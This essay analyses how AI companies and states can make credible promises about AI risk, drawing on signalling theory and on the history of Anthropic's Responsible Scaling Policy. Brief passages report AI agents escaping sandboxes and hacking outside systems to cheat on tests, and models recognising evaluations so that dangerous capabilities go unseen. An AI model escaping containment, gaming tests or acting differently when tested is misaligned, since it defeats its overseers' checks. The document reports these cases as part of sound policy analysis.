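# How institutions can credibly demonstrate commitment to managing AI risks

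## Why promises about AI risk are hard to believe

Governments and the companies that build advanced AI have made many public promises about managing its risks. Most concern severe harms, such as a model that breaks into computer systems, helps a novice make a biological weapon, or can't be controlled by its makers. Few are legally binding, so the regulators, customers, employees and rival states that rely on them have to judge whether an institution will keep its promises, usually while knowing much less than the institution does.

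The companies that matter most here are the frontier developers, which build the most capable AI models of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned about authoritarian governments, then said that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". His reasons were that these companies control the data centres, train the models and may be able to influence their many millions of users.

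### Who promises what

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk from their models, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). They also agreed to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how a developer will assess and reduce severe risks from its models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

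Promises about oversight come from the board level. When OpenAI sought to become a for-profit company, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained governance commitments from it as a condition of their approval. Shreves points out in *AI Alignment Is a Governance Problem* that no real commercial pressure has yet tested those commitments.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a promise the United States might make to its rivals, that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, even once it could.

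The main rounds of promises about AI risk began in 2023, when leading American companies gave the White House voluntary commitments and governments held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Further summits followed in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and India in 2026. On 12 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind publicly agreed that the industry should slow down. Later that month six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and audits, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies have kept these promises unevenly. Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had published no safety framework by late 2025, and Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that an outside review found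 leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

### Three reasons for doubt

Game theorists and scholars of international relations use the term "credible commitment" for a promise worth relying on. Patell and Guest define a commitment as a pledge to do or not do something in the future, and consider it credible if the other side believes the pledge will be kept. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives nearly the same definition. But people believe many false promises, so a more useful standard is that others have good reason to expect the institution to keep its promise, because it is both able and motivated to do so.

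Cheap talk is a statement that someone can make and abandon without consequences. Promises about AI risk are rarely cheap talk in this strict sense. According to a reader's comment in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, a company that drops such a promise risks looking hypocritical to regulators and its own staff, facing claims of deceptive advertising and, if its shares trade publicly, being liable for misleading shareholders. But these consequences depend on somebody noticing. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a forum post that otherwise welcomed the Seoul promises, complained that people give almost no attention to what the companies' policies contain or whether they are followed.

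A purely self-interested institution that can keep a promise has reason to do so when the chance of getting caught breaking it, multiplied by the penalty, is larger than the gain from breaking it. A listener can misjudge any of these quantities, as well as whether the institution is able to keep the promise at all.

**Hidden intentions.** A company's statements about AI safety reveal little about its intentions, because a company that cared only about sales would also have good reason to make them, just as a careless tenant would promise a landlord to look after the flat. When Amodei proposed new regulation in September 2026, the investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei was surely sincere and that the proposals would be good for his business in the long run. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports the remark as one sign of a general distrust of the industry. Baker may be right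 on both counts, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company is acting from conscience or for profit when both are reasons to do the same thing.

Even people inside an AI company can find it hard to know whether it is keeping its safety promises. Former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati testified under oath in 2026 that chief executive Sam Altman had once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes her testimony, which she gave in a suit Elon Musk had brought over OpenAI's shift toward profit. A jury rejected the suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and her account remains the word of one witness. But if it is accurate, a senior executive could not rely on what she was told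 about a safety check in her own company, and the public has much less information than she had.

**Changed incentives.** Suppose a neighbour sincerely agrees in April to sell you his car in October for $8,000. Over the summer, used cars become scarce, and his car would now sell for $12,000. His gain from breaking the promise (G) has risen from nothing to $4,000, while the penalty for breaking it (P) is still only some awkwardness between you.

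Patell and Guest describe two versions of this problem for states. In a "power shift", the promiser becomes so much stronger that penalties that once looked heavy no longer matter. If AI brings enormous economic growth, sums that seem very large today might look trivial. In a "type shift", the promiser itself changes, because new people take over or the old ones come to want different things. Both problems apply to companies too, though probably less strongly, since even a very rich company still faces courts and customers. The sums involved are already growing. Olson reported in the same September article that Anthropic was expected to seek $100 billion soon from new shareholders at a valuation of $2 trillion.

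Competitors can also raise G. The shop owners on a street might all like to close on Sundays, but an owner who closes alone loses that day's trade. This is a collective action problem, in which each party would accept a restraint if the others did but loses by accepting it alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, described his company's position similarly when he told *TIME* that it could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him and notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted as much in July 2024. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that got in the way of returns, so even a company founded to pursue safety would come under pressure to maximise profit. One partial remedy, which *AI companies' commitments*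 recommends, is a conditional promise, in which a company commits to a restraint if its competitors do the same.

**Inability.** A builder promises you a new kitchen by June. He is honest, would be ashamed to let you down, and faces a stiff penalty if he is late. But he has only one assistant and four other kitchens to finish, and neither his honesty nor the penalty gives him the time or workers he needs.

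A company can sincerely promise to contain a dangerous AI model and then fail to do so. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, lists events from ten weeks in the summer of 2026, including reports that AI agents broke out of the closed environments meant to hold them and hacked outside systems to cheat on their tests. The Seoul promise also assumes that a developer can tell when a model has crossed a threshold, but Bengio and colleagues find that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. Government promises are hard to rely on too. Chatham House, the London policy institute, judges that most international institutions lack the enforcement powers to constrain either states or the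 industry.

### The argument from capacity, cost and refusal

One response is to focus less on the wording of promises and more on the institution making them, asking whether it can govern itself, whether it has accepted real losses for ethical reasons, and whether it has turned down work. No single text seems to make the whole argument. KO Insights' *The Anthropic Test*, a consultancy's advice to organisations, comes closest. It recommends publishing commitments, writing red lines into contracts and rehearsing how to respond under pressure. Otherwise, the parts of the argument come from different people, several of whom were writing about other subjects.

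An institution that is unable to keep its promises needs governance capacity, which means the authority, information, staff, money and procedures to carry out its own decisions about risk. Greyline Research, a small policy site, argues in *Governance capacity gap* that a commitment to fairness means little if nobody has the authority, expertise or resources to test whether a system is fair. The same is true of a commitment to stop training a model. Capacity can also help when incentives change, provided the right people hold it. After OpenAI's nonprofit board failed to control the company, Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argued that self-regulation is worth considering only if companies shield the people responsible for the public benefit from the profit motive and the ordinary chain of command. Freese (2026) argues in *A Safety Promise Is Not a Safety Mechanism* that if the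 company sets the threshold for stopping, judges whether the model has crossed it and bears the cost of stopping, society still depends on voluntary restraint, however well staffed the safety team is.

Costly commitments help outsiders judge intentions they can't see. A landlord learns more from a large deposit than from a tenant's assurance, because a careless tenant expects to lose the deposit. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied this idea to AI in a 2023 brief on costly signals, which it defines as statements or actions that would harm the sender if it backed down. The argument under examination adds that the sender should accept the loss for ethical reasons. Companies often spend large sums for commercial reasons, such as attracting customers, and that spending isn't evidence of ethical commitment. In *Claude vs. The Pentagon*, the philosopher Evan Arnet (2026) notes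 that many philosophers treat moral reasons as overriding all others, so doing right can require surprisingly large sacrifices. He also recognizes that sacrifices are hard to judge from outside. A loss that would ruin a small firm may hardly affect a company worth billions.

Refusing work is some evidence that a company will keep its promises when its incentives change, because the refusal comes when breaking the promise would be profitable. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. It did so at the risk of losing the government contract, according to *AI, Ethics and Business Collide in Anthropic's Standoff with the Pentagon* (Mitchell, 2026). A much smaller case may have been harder on the company involved. In *Turning Away Our First Client*, Straus recalls that his AI consultancy rejected its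 first potential client on ethical grounds in January 2018, the month it opened, when all its work was finding clients, though this is the founder's own account and a flattering one.

Refusals also need interpreting, because organisations abandon AI projects for many reasons. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) want the decision not to build a system to count as a responsible practice in its own right. But their review of the literature, a database of AI incidents and a survey of practitioners found that ethical concerns were only one of six kinds of reason for abandoning projects. The others were feedback from outsiders and staff, technical problems, organisational politics, lack of resources, and legal concerns. A company that drops a project because the data were poor has shown nothing about its principles, even if it says it acted on them. Even a sincere refusal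 may change little. In *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026), the Internet Governance Project praises Anthropic's stand but observes that a more accommodating competitor can immediately undercut such a company.

### Rival tests

Many people would judge AI companies by something other than their commitments, most directly by measuring the safety of their models. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an American-led standards body to test models, and that Elon Musk wants rival companies to test each other's. Such tests are appealing because a company's good or bad intentions don't determine whether its models are safe. A more demanding test requires a safety case, a structured, auditable argument that a system is very unlikely to cause catastrophe. *AI companies are unlikely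 to make high-assurance safety cases* suggests that the standard might be a total existential risk below 0.25% over the company's lifetime, and argues that companies probably won't meet it.

Reliable measurement would settle much of the doubt about these promises, but measurement is less reliable when models can recognise a test. It also covers only existing models, while the most important promises concern models that haven't been built yet. Someone also has to act on a bad result, which depends on governance capacity. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as a duty to fix the problems testers find.

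Others would rely on the law. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, former members of OpenAI's board, conclude in *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board* (2024) that self-governance cannot withstand the pressure of profit and that governments must build effective rules. Nguyen wants Congress to authorise a self-regulatory organisation with enforcement powers, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Arnet's essay also supports this side, because he sees the repeated need for sacrifice in order to do right as a sign that society's incentives are badly wrong. The case for relying on the law is probably the strongest challenge to the three-part argument, because a large enough legal penalty makes a promise believable whatever the company's character.

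Lawmaking is slow to respond to AI. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a tree who needs a full day to say hello. The law also permits many uses of AI that a company might object to. The Pentagon asked to use Anthropic's model "for all lawful purposes", and the Internet Governance Project points out that American agencies may lawfully buy personal data in bulk and analyse them with AI, even where this amounts to mass surveillance. A promise only to obey the law would have given Anthropic no reason to object to that use.

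A company might also point to the quality of its safety research as evidence of its commitment. Other scientists can check published research, and a developer that understands its models is better placed to keep its promises about them. However, Olson reports that many critics find some of the field's work thin and too focused on the probability of doomsday, and that several research organisations employ former staff of the companies they study and accept free use of their models. Good research also doesn't guarantee that a company will act on it. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* describes developers that downsize or sideline their safety teams to get products to market, and a company can do that while its researchers keep publishing excellent work.

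## How cost makes a promise believable

A tenant's deposit puts off careless applicants, so the landlord learns something about anyone willing to pay it. It also gives whoever moves in a reason to look after the flat, whatever his habits were before.

According to *International Institutions* (Martin, 2010), scholars of international relations often confused information with incentives until the political scientist James Fearon separated them. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes leaders who "sink costs", by paying for something expensive such as mobilising troops, from leaders who "tie hands", by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through. An AI company that cites its spending on safety research is pointing to a sunk cost. Sunk costs can be good evidence of commitment, but only under a fairly demanding condition.

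### A cost paid up front

Suppose two AI companies make the same safety promise, but only one means it. Either could back the promise by building a laboratory to test its models, at a cost it couldn't recover. Suppose also that being believed is worth 100 to the sincere company and 40 to the insincere one. If the laboratory costs 60, the sincere company would gain 40 by building it, and the insincere one would lose 20. Only the sincere company would build it, so outsiders could tell the two apart. Any cost between 40 and 100 would separate them, because below 40 both would build the laboratory and above 100 neither would.

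If the values were reversed, so that being believed was worth 40 to the sincere company and 100 to the insincere one, the insincere company would pay any cost that the sincere one would. Building the laboratory at a cost of 60 would then be evidence of insincerity, because only the company that plans to break its promise would be willing to build it.

A cost that is the same for both companies therefore identifies the sincere one only if that company gains more from being believed. A cost can also separate them if it is lower for the sincere company. The economist Michael Spence built his theory of signals on this possibility. In an example from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), an employer can't tell which applicants will produce work worth 1 and which will produce work worth 2. Education teaches them nothing useful in this model, but each unit costs the less productive applicants 1,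 counting effort as well as money, and the more productive ones only 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units would raise any applicant's pay by 1. It would cost the less productive applicants 1.5, so they don't get the education, but it costs the more productive ones only 0.75, so they do. The employer can then tell the two groups apart perfectly by their education.

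Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would sort applicants equally well, so raising it from 1.2 to 1.8 only makes the good applicants do more. Likewise, once a commitment costs enough to deter an insincere AI company, spending more, such as by doubling a safety budget, adds no evidence of sincerity.

Spence's example also suggests looking for acts that put little burden on an honest company but would seriously harm a dishonest one. Letting outsiders read the records of internal safety tests is such an act, because it does much more damage to a company that has been hiding bad results than to one whose records are in order.

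Nobody has measured how much AI companies value being believed. A sincere company might value it highly because it hopes competitors will match its restraint. An insincere company wants the customers and light regulation that come with trust, as well as whatever it can gain by breaking the promise later, which depends on the penalty.

### A penalty for breaking the promise

The classic account of tying hands is the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe he'll stop at $16,000. Saying so is useless, because any buyer would say it. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller sees the bet, she has to believe him, because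 he has given himself a reason to stop at $16,000.

Schelling applied the same reasoning to promises, writing that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". Law textbooks list this right among a corporation's privileges. A company that no one could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract.

A self-interested institution that can keep its promise has reason to do so when **q × P > G**, where q is the chance of getting caught breaking it, P is the loss if caught, and G is the gain from breaking it. As an invented example, suppose a company has promised to hold a model back until it passes certain tests. Releasing the model early would bring in $500 million (G), but if outsiders found out, the company would lose $2 billion in fines, lawsuits and departing customers (P).

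With a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is $200 million, and the company does better by breaking its promise. With a 30% chance, the expected penalty is $600 million, and the company does better by keeping it. Keeping the promise becomes the better choice above 25%. The chance of getting caught changes the company's best choice even though its character and the size of the penalty stay the same. Outside audits can raise the chance of getting caught, q, and laws can raise the penalty, P.

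If G were twelve times larger, the company would gain $6 billion by breaking its promise. The penalty would still be $2 billion, so the promise would not be believable even if the company were certain to get caught.

A twelvefold change is realistic in this industry. *Fortune* reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that Anthropic's quarterly revenue had risen from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year. Revenue isn't the same as G, the extra profit from breaking one particular promise, and Anthropic made an operating loss in that quarter. Still, the money that depends on a launch date probably grows with the business, while a penalty fixed in dollars doesn't. Some other penalties do grow, because a company with twelve times as many customers can lose twelve times as many. If P in the example also rose twelvefold, to $24 billion, a 30% chance of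 getting caught would again be enough. The danger is greatest where the penalty is a fixed sum or where customers wouldn't care about the broken promise.

Schelling's buyer also has to worry that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, which would free the buyer to pay more. A company that writes a promise into its own policy and keeps the right to rewrite the policy has much the same weakness, because it can release itself from the promise without anyone else's agreement.

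The other party must also be able to see whether the promiser has kept the promise. Where this is impossible, Schelling recommends promising something related that people can observe, as a shop pays its sales staff by commission because it can't measure their effort. Because a promise to "develop AI responsibly" is almost impossible to check, a developer could instead promise to publish test results thirty days before releasing a model, which is easy to check but covers much less. Schelling adds that visible loopholes weaken a commitment, because everyone can foresee the promiser using them.

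Tying hands is attractive to a sincere institution, which expects never to incur the penalty. In Fearon's models, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying hands brings a greater risk of war. Leaders in the models also never bluff with either kind of signal, which Fearon found puzzling because real leaders sometimes do.

Governments may tie their hands much less often than the theory suggests. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states have avoided binding themselves, both during the Cold War and since, for fear of being dragged into the wrong war. AI companies have a similar but milder worry. A rule that seems wise this year may look pointless after two more generations of models, and a company bound by it could lose its lead for nothing. So a company that declines to bind itself isn't necessarily acting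 in bad faith. But its reason for caution doesn't make its promise any stronger, and outsiders should rely on that promise only as far as q, P and G justify.

### Four kinds of cost

The political scientist Kai Quek noticed that sinking costs and tying hands differ in whether the signaller bears the cost now or later, and in whether that cost depends on what the signaller does next. He combined these two distinctions in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) and found two combinations that Fearon's pair did not cover, which he called installment costs and reducible costs.

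| Kind of cost | When the institution pays | Does it depend on keeping the promise? | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Building a facility to test AI models |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Running a system for years that accounts for the AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes: keeping the promise recovers some or all of it | Leaving money with a third party that returns it if the company keeps its word |
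| Tying hands | Later | Yes: only a promise-breaker pays | Publicly promising to test every model before release, and losing customers if it doesn't |

CSET's 2023 brief applied Quek's scheme to AI and is the source of the examples of the testing facility, the chip accounting and the public promise to test. Its example of a reducible cost was investment in models whose workings are easier to understand. That fits the definition only loosely, since a company may earn the money back through better products whether or not it keeps any promise. A deposit that is returned only if the company keeps its promise fits better.

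Most real acts combine several kinds of cost. Quek notes that when the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. Similarly, an AI company that sets up a safety team pays recruitment costs upfront and salaries for years. The payer may stop paying installments, so Quek observes that some of them need a tying-hands arrangement behind them. If a company announces a five-year safety budget but faces no consequence for cutting it in year two, the budget is itself only a promise.

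To see which costs persuade people, Quek ran four online experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that an unnamed country had threatened war over territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then judged how likely the country was to carry out its threat. For sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands, only the high cost made the threat more believable than no cost did. Reducible costs made it more believable even when they were low.

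These experiments give some reason to favour deposits, but they were deliberately artificial. They concerned threats between countries with no names or histories, and measured people's beliefs, which can differ from what a government or company will do. In an earlier, less encouraging experiment by Quek, people playing a bargaining game were more likely to sink costs when they had more resolve, as the theory predicts, but their opponents were equally likely to back down with or without the signal.

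### When the promiser becomes stronger, or someone else

Patell and Guest ask what happens to these four kinds of cost when the promiser may become enormously powerful. They write about states, particularly an American promise not to threaten rivals' survival. Two problems are much more severe here than in ordinary diplomacy. The promiser may become too powerful for the penalties to deter it (the power shift problem), or it may come to want different things (the type shift problem).

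Sunk costs are the least effective. A peaceful United States and an aggressive one would both like to stop rivals from attacking before it becomes too strong, but the aggressive one gains more from the delay because it could then dominate them. It would therefore bear any sunk cost that the peaceful one would, and wait. This reverses the order of values in the example of the two companies. Suppose that 10 of the insincere company's 40 came from what it hoped to gain by breaking the promise later. If AI raises that later gain to 100, being believed is worth 130 to the insincere company and still 100 to the sincere one, so the insincere company would accept any cost that the sincere one would. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since an aggressive state will bear them until it is ready to strike.

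Tying hands means arranging to be penalized for breaking a promise. This changes the incentives, but it is hard to make the penalty large enough. American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to gain from it. Other states usually punish a promise-breaker by refusing to deal with it in future, and a dominant country could ignore that penalty.

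Patell and Guest put more hope in reducible costs. The United States could place assets in escrow, where a third party returns them only if the promise is kept. But with ordinary escrow, the promiser can behave well until it gets them back and then attack. To avoid this, Patell and Guest suggest that the United States house a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and keep using them remotely, with no return date. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. However, an aggressive superpower might take them back by force, and the power shift could make any deposit too small. Patell and Guest also wonder about depositing prized historical artifacts instead, since AI can't make those more plentiful.

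Their discussion of companies is short and mostly explains why they concentrate on government, so it is unclear how much of this applies to companies. The argument about sunk costs, though, seems to apply almost unchanged. Both a sincere AI company and an insincere one would like to avoid strict regulation while they grow, and the insincere one may gain more from avoiding it. A large safety budget could therefore be part of either company's plan.

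The power shift is less of a problem for companies, since a government can still punish even a dominant one. But a government may become reluctant to punish a company it depends on, for instance as a military supplier. Escrow is also easier for companies, since an ordinary bank could hold the deposit and the company is unlikely to take it back by force. The size of the deposit is still a problem. In the earlier example, with G at $6 billion and a 30% chance of getting caught, the company would have to risk more than $20 billion, which exceeds Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

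Changing intentions may well be a bigger problem for companies than for states. A takeover, new investors or a founder's departure can change a company's goals within weeks. But a contract with an outside party usually remains binding when the chief executive leaves. An outsider worried about who will run the company in three years should therefore rely more on enforceable obligations than on the current leaders' good character, however well they have demonstrated it.

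Patell and Guest also argue that a rival country that isn't sure America will gain such power, or would want to use it this way, needs only enough reassurance to decide against a preventive war, not complete proof of restraint. Regulators are often in a similar position. A signal that is only somewhat informative can help a regulator decide whether to inspect a company every month or every year.

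### Removing the option to break the promise

If no penalty is large enough, an institution could try to make breaking the promise impossible. Patell and Guest call this a "foreclosure guarantee". A man who wants to stop gambling can raise the penalty for relapsing by asking friends to scold him if he does. If he instead asks the casino to ban him for life, and the ban works, he can't gamble there however tempted he is.

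A state could guarantee that its AI systems lack certain dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons, or that they have these abilities but will refuse to use them, even when their operators ask. Patell and Guest think both guarantees would be very hard to give. No one yet knows how to make AI systems refuse requests reliably. Rivals would have to verify that the systems they know about are safe and that no secret ones exist, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. Even a system with no dangerous abilities could contribute to ordinary science that leads to new weapons.

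AI systems also help build their successors, so each generation would have to refuse to work on one that lacked the guarantee. That might lock in mistakes in a model's goals, which developers need to be able to correct. Specially designed hardware might enforce limits on how people use AI chips, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that it could take several years to develop.

A developer could make a narrower commitment by leaving the most dangerous material on biological weapons out of a model's training data. Outside experts could then test whether the finished model helps someone trying to make such a weapon, so they wouldn't need to trust the company's character. But the commitment would cover only that model, and the company could put the material back next year or train a different model that nobody outside knows about. Removing a capability this way replaces the problem of judging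 a company's intentions with that of checking its systems, which is progress only where outsiders can check them.

### An early test case

CSET's brief included a case study of signalling by AI companies, now mainly of historical interest. In March 2023 OpenAI published a "system card" for its model GPT-4, a long document describing the risks the company had found in testing and what it had done about them. Anthropic had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it publicly until March 2023, several months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The brief treated the system card as a signal of OpenAI's concern for safety, but judged that the rush set off by ChatGPT had overshadowed it. It rated Anthropic's delay more favourably, as a costly signal of restraint. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was comparing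 her own company unfavourably with a competitor.

The delay was a sunk cost, probably a large one in hindsight, since ChatGPT took the lead in a market that Anthropic might have opened. But a signal reveals intentions only through the cost the sender expected when it acted. In 2022 few people foresaw how popular chatbots would become, and a young company with no established customers may have expected to give up little. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* allows for this when it warns that commercial actors may understand costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional.

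The delay also did not bind Anthropic to anything. It was evidence about the company's priorities in 2022, when it was a small business and waiting cost it months of sales. By 2026 a similar delay could have cost billions. Outsiders who treated the earlier restraint as a guide to how the company would behave later would have made the mistake Patell and Guest warn about.

### When safety documents cost nothing to write

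GPT-4's system card took a lot of work to write. Today an AI company could have its own model produce a polished hundred-page draft on risk management within an hour. By Spence's reasoning, this should make such documents much less informative, because a document separates good companies from bad ones only if the bad ones find it harder to produce.

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* studies this problem in hiring and startup investment. It starts from the idea that signals are credible insofar as they take "differential knowledge and effort to produce". In the working-paper version, giving applicants access to ChatGPT made employers and investors 4 to 9% less accurate at identifying experts. The loss was modest, and accuracy rose for applicants from non-English-speaking countries, perhaps because clumsy English had been hiding their abilities. But current models write far better than those used in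 the experiments, so the loss today could be larger.

Safety documents can still be informative if they contain things that would be expensive for a careless company to publish. These include test results that an outsider can reproduce, admissions that might put off customers, and specific statements that could land the company in court if false. A reader should probably skip the paragraphs about values and look for claims the company would regret if they proved false.

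In *Three Ceilings*, Bauer (2026) expects legal liability to replace impressive work as a sign of quality in the market for expert services such as legal advice. When anyone can produce an impressive memorandum, a good adviser can stand out by promising to pay if the advice fails, because a bad adviser expects to pay more often. Bauer shows that this has limits, which bear directly on q and P. Suppose bad advice would cost a client $10 million, but the client could prove the failure only half the time. The adviser would have to promise $20 million to cover the client's loss on average. American courts generally won't enforce an agreed payment much above the actual loss, and the adviser may not have $20 million. Since January 2026, some insurers have also excluded generative AI from their liability cover, which makes such promises harder to fund.

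Proof may become even harder as models improve. Bauer argues that different models increasingly share the mistakes that remain, so an AI reviewer is likely to miss the errors that an AI author makes. The paper cites a study of nine AI judges whose scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with how similar each judge was to the model it was judging.

Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm, so has an interest in the value of human expertise. The paper's figures come from a model with assumed inputs and aren't estimates of real markets. But its limits apply at least as much to AI developers. If a developer and its outside reviewers rely on similar models, q could be low for the errors that matter most. The harm from a serious misuse of AI could also exceed the value of everything the developer owns, and then even a sincere promise to pay would cover only part of the damage.

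### The marketing objection

A sceptic might reply that costly acts by AI companies are often just advertising. A company that turns down a contract or delays a product gets headlines about its principles, which bring in customers. This objection is correct for sunk costs, because what matters is the cost after subtracting any commercial benefit. Suppose the two companies from the first example, which value being believed at 100 and 40, could each refuse a contract worth 60. If each expects the publicity to bring in 50 from new customers, refusing costs only 10, so the insincere company would refuse too. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon raises this question, since it put a government contract at risk but also won the company public praise.

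Whether a refusal was a sacrifice depends on the publicity the company could reasonably expect when it decided. A refusal that unexpectedly proves popular was still a sacrifice. Outsiders can seldom know what executives expected, but they can ask whether the company announced its decision or the news leaked out, and whether rivals, who could have had the same publicity, copied it. If good publicity made refusal profitable, more companies would be refusing.

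When a company has tied its hands, its motive matters much less. A company might present itself as the safe choice for purely cynical reasons and attract many customers who care about safety. Those customers will leave if it breaks its promises, so its advertising has raised P. The company now has a selfish reason to behave as a sincere one would. Spence made a similar point about the job applicants in his model, whose education can work as a signal even if they don't think of it as one.

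Marketing might even be useful. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues that much advice to companies on making their technology better for society ignores whether they have any incentive to follow it. Customers who reward safety provide that incentive, but only if there are enough of them and they can tell when a company has let them down. This incentive also favours safety measures that are easy to publicise. A company has little commercial reason to spend money on internal checks that customers will not hear about.

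A company's motives matter most in these unobserved decisions. If the chance of getting caught is 1%, a penalty has to exceed $50 billion to outweigh a gain of $500 million, and few companies could pay that. When detection is this unlikely, a promise depends almost entirely on whether the people making the decision would keep it for its own sake.

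## Written promises to pause, and what happened to them

Frontier developers have mostly tried to bind themselves with if-then commitments, promises to take a stated precaution if a model reaches a stated level of capability. Similarly, a swimming pool might require a second lifeguard once fifty people are in the water, and stop admitting people if no second lifeguard is available.

The AI version has the same four parts. A developer names a capability threshold, such as the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. It tests whether any of its models has reached that threshold. If one has, the developer must have a particular safeguard in place, such as filters that block dangerous requests. If the safeguard isn't ready, the pause commitment requires the developer to stop training or releasing the model until it is.

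If-then commitments appeal to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. Someone who doubts that models will ever help make weapons can readily sign one, expecting never to have to pause. For the same reason, signing is weak evidence of commitment. The developer has to keep the promise only later, if at all, and by then it may have much more to lose by stopping.

### The first policy

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

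Anthropic (2026) explains that the policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was a basic set, and ASL-3 a stricter one for models that could, among other things, help people make dangerous weapons. Anthropic defined these two in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, planning to define them once it knew more. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards could not keep up with its models. The AI commentator Mowshowitz quotes the full sentence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

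The policy seems to have changed what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company could no longer show that its newest model was safely below the threshold for biological weapons, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. These included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without the policy. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and the classifiers sometimes blocked legitimate customers. Karnofsky is not a neutral source, since he works at Anthropic and is married to its president, but a company under no pressure would have had little reason to accept these problems.

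Anthropic also kept adjusting the rules. Anthropic (2026) admits in its online version history that during the first year it finished one round of tests three days late and omitted some standard techniques from others. Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the testing interval from three months to six because, Anthropic argued, rushing made the tests worse. Version 2.1, in March 2025, dropped a promise to have the tests for the next safety level ready by the time Anthropic built models at the current one.

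Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025. It removed sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee bent on theft, from the list of people ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic's reason was that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users bypassing a model's safeguards. That may be right, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month that it first had to meet it, and it didn't need anyone outside the company to approve the change.

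### How the escape clauses widened

An escape clause lets an institution set a promise aside under stated conditions. Williams and Freund quote the escape clauses in the first two versions of Anthropic's policy. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence.

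From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The other developer no longer had to be a bad actor, nor did a catastrophe have to be near. If it did so, Anthropic promised to press the US government to regulate the risk. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers seem to have missed it.

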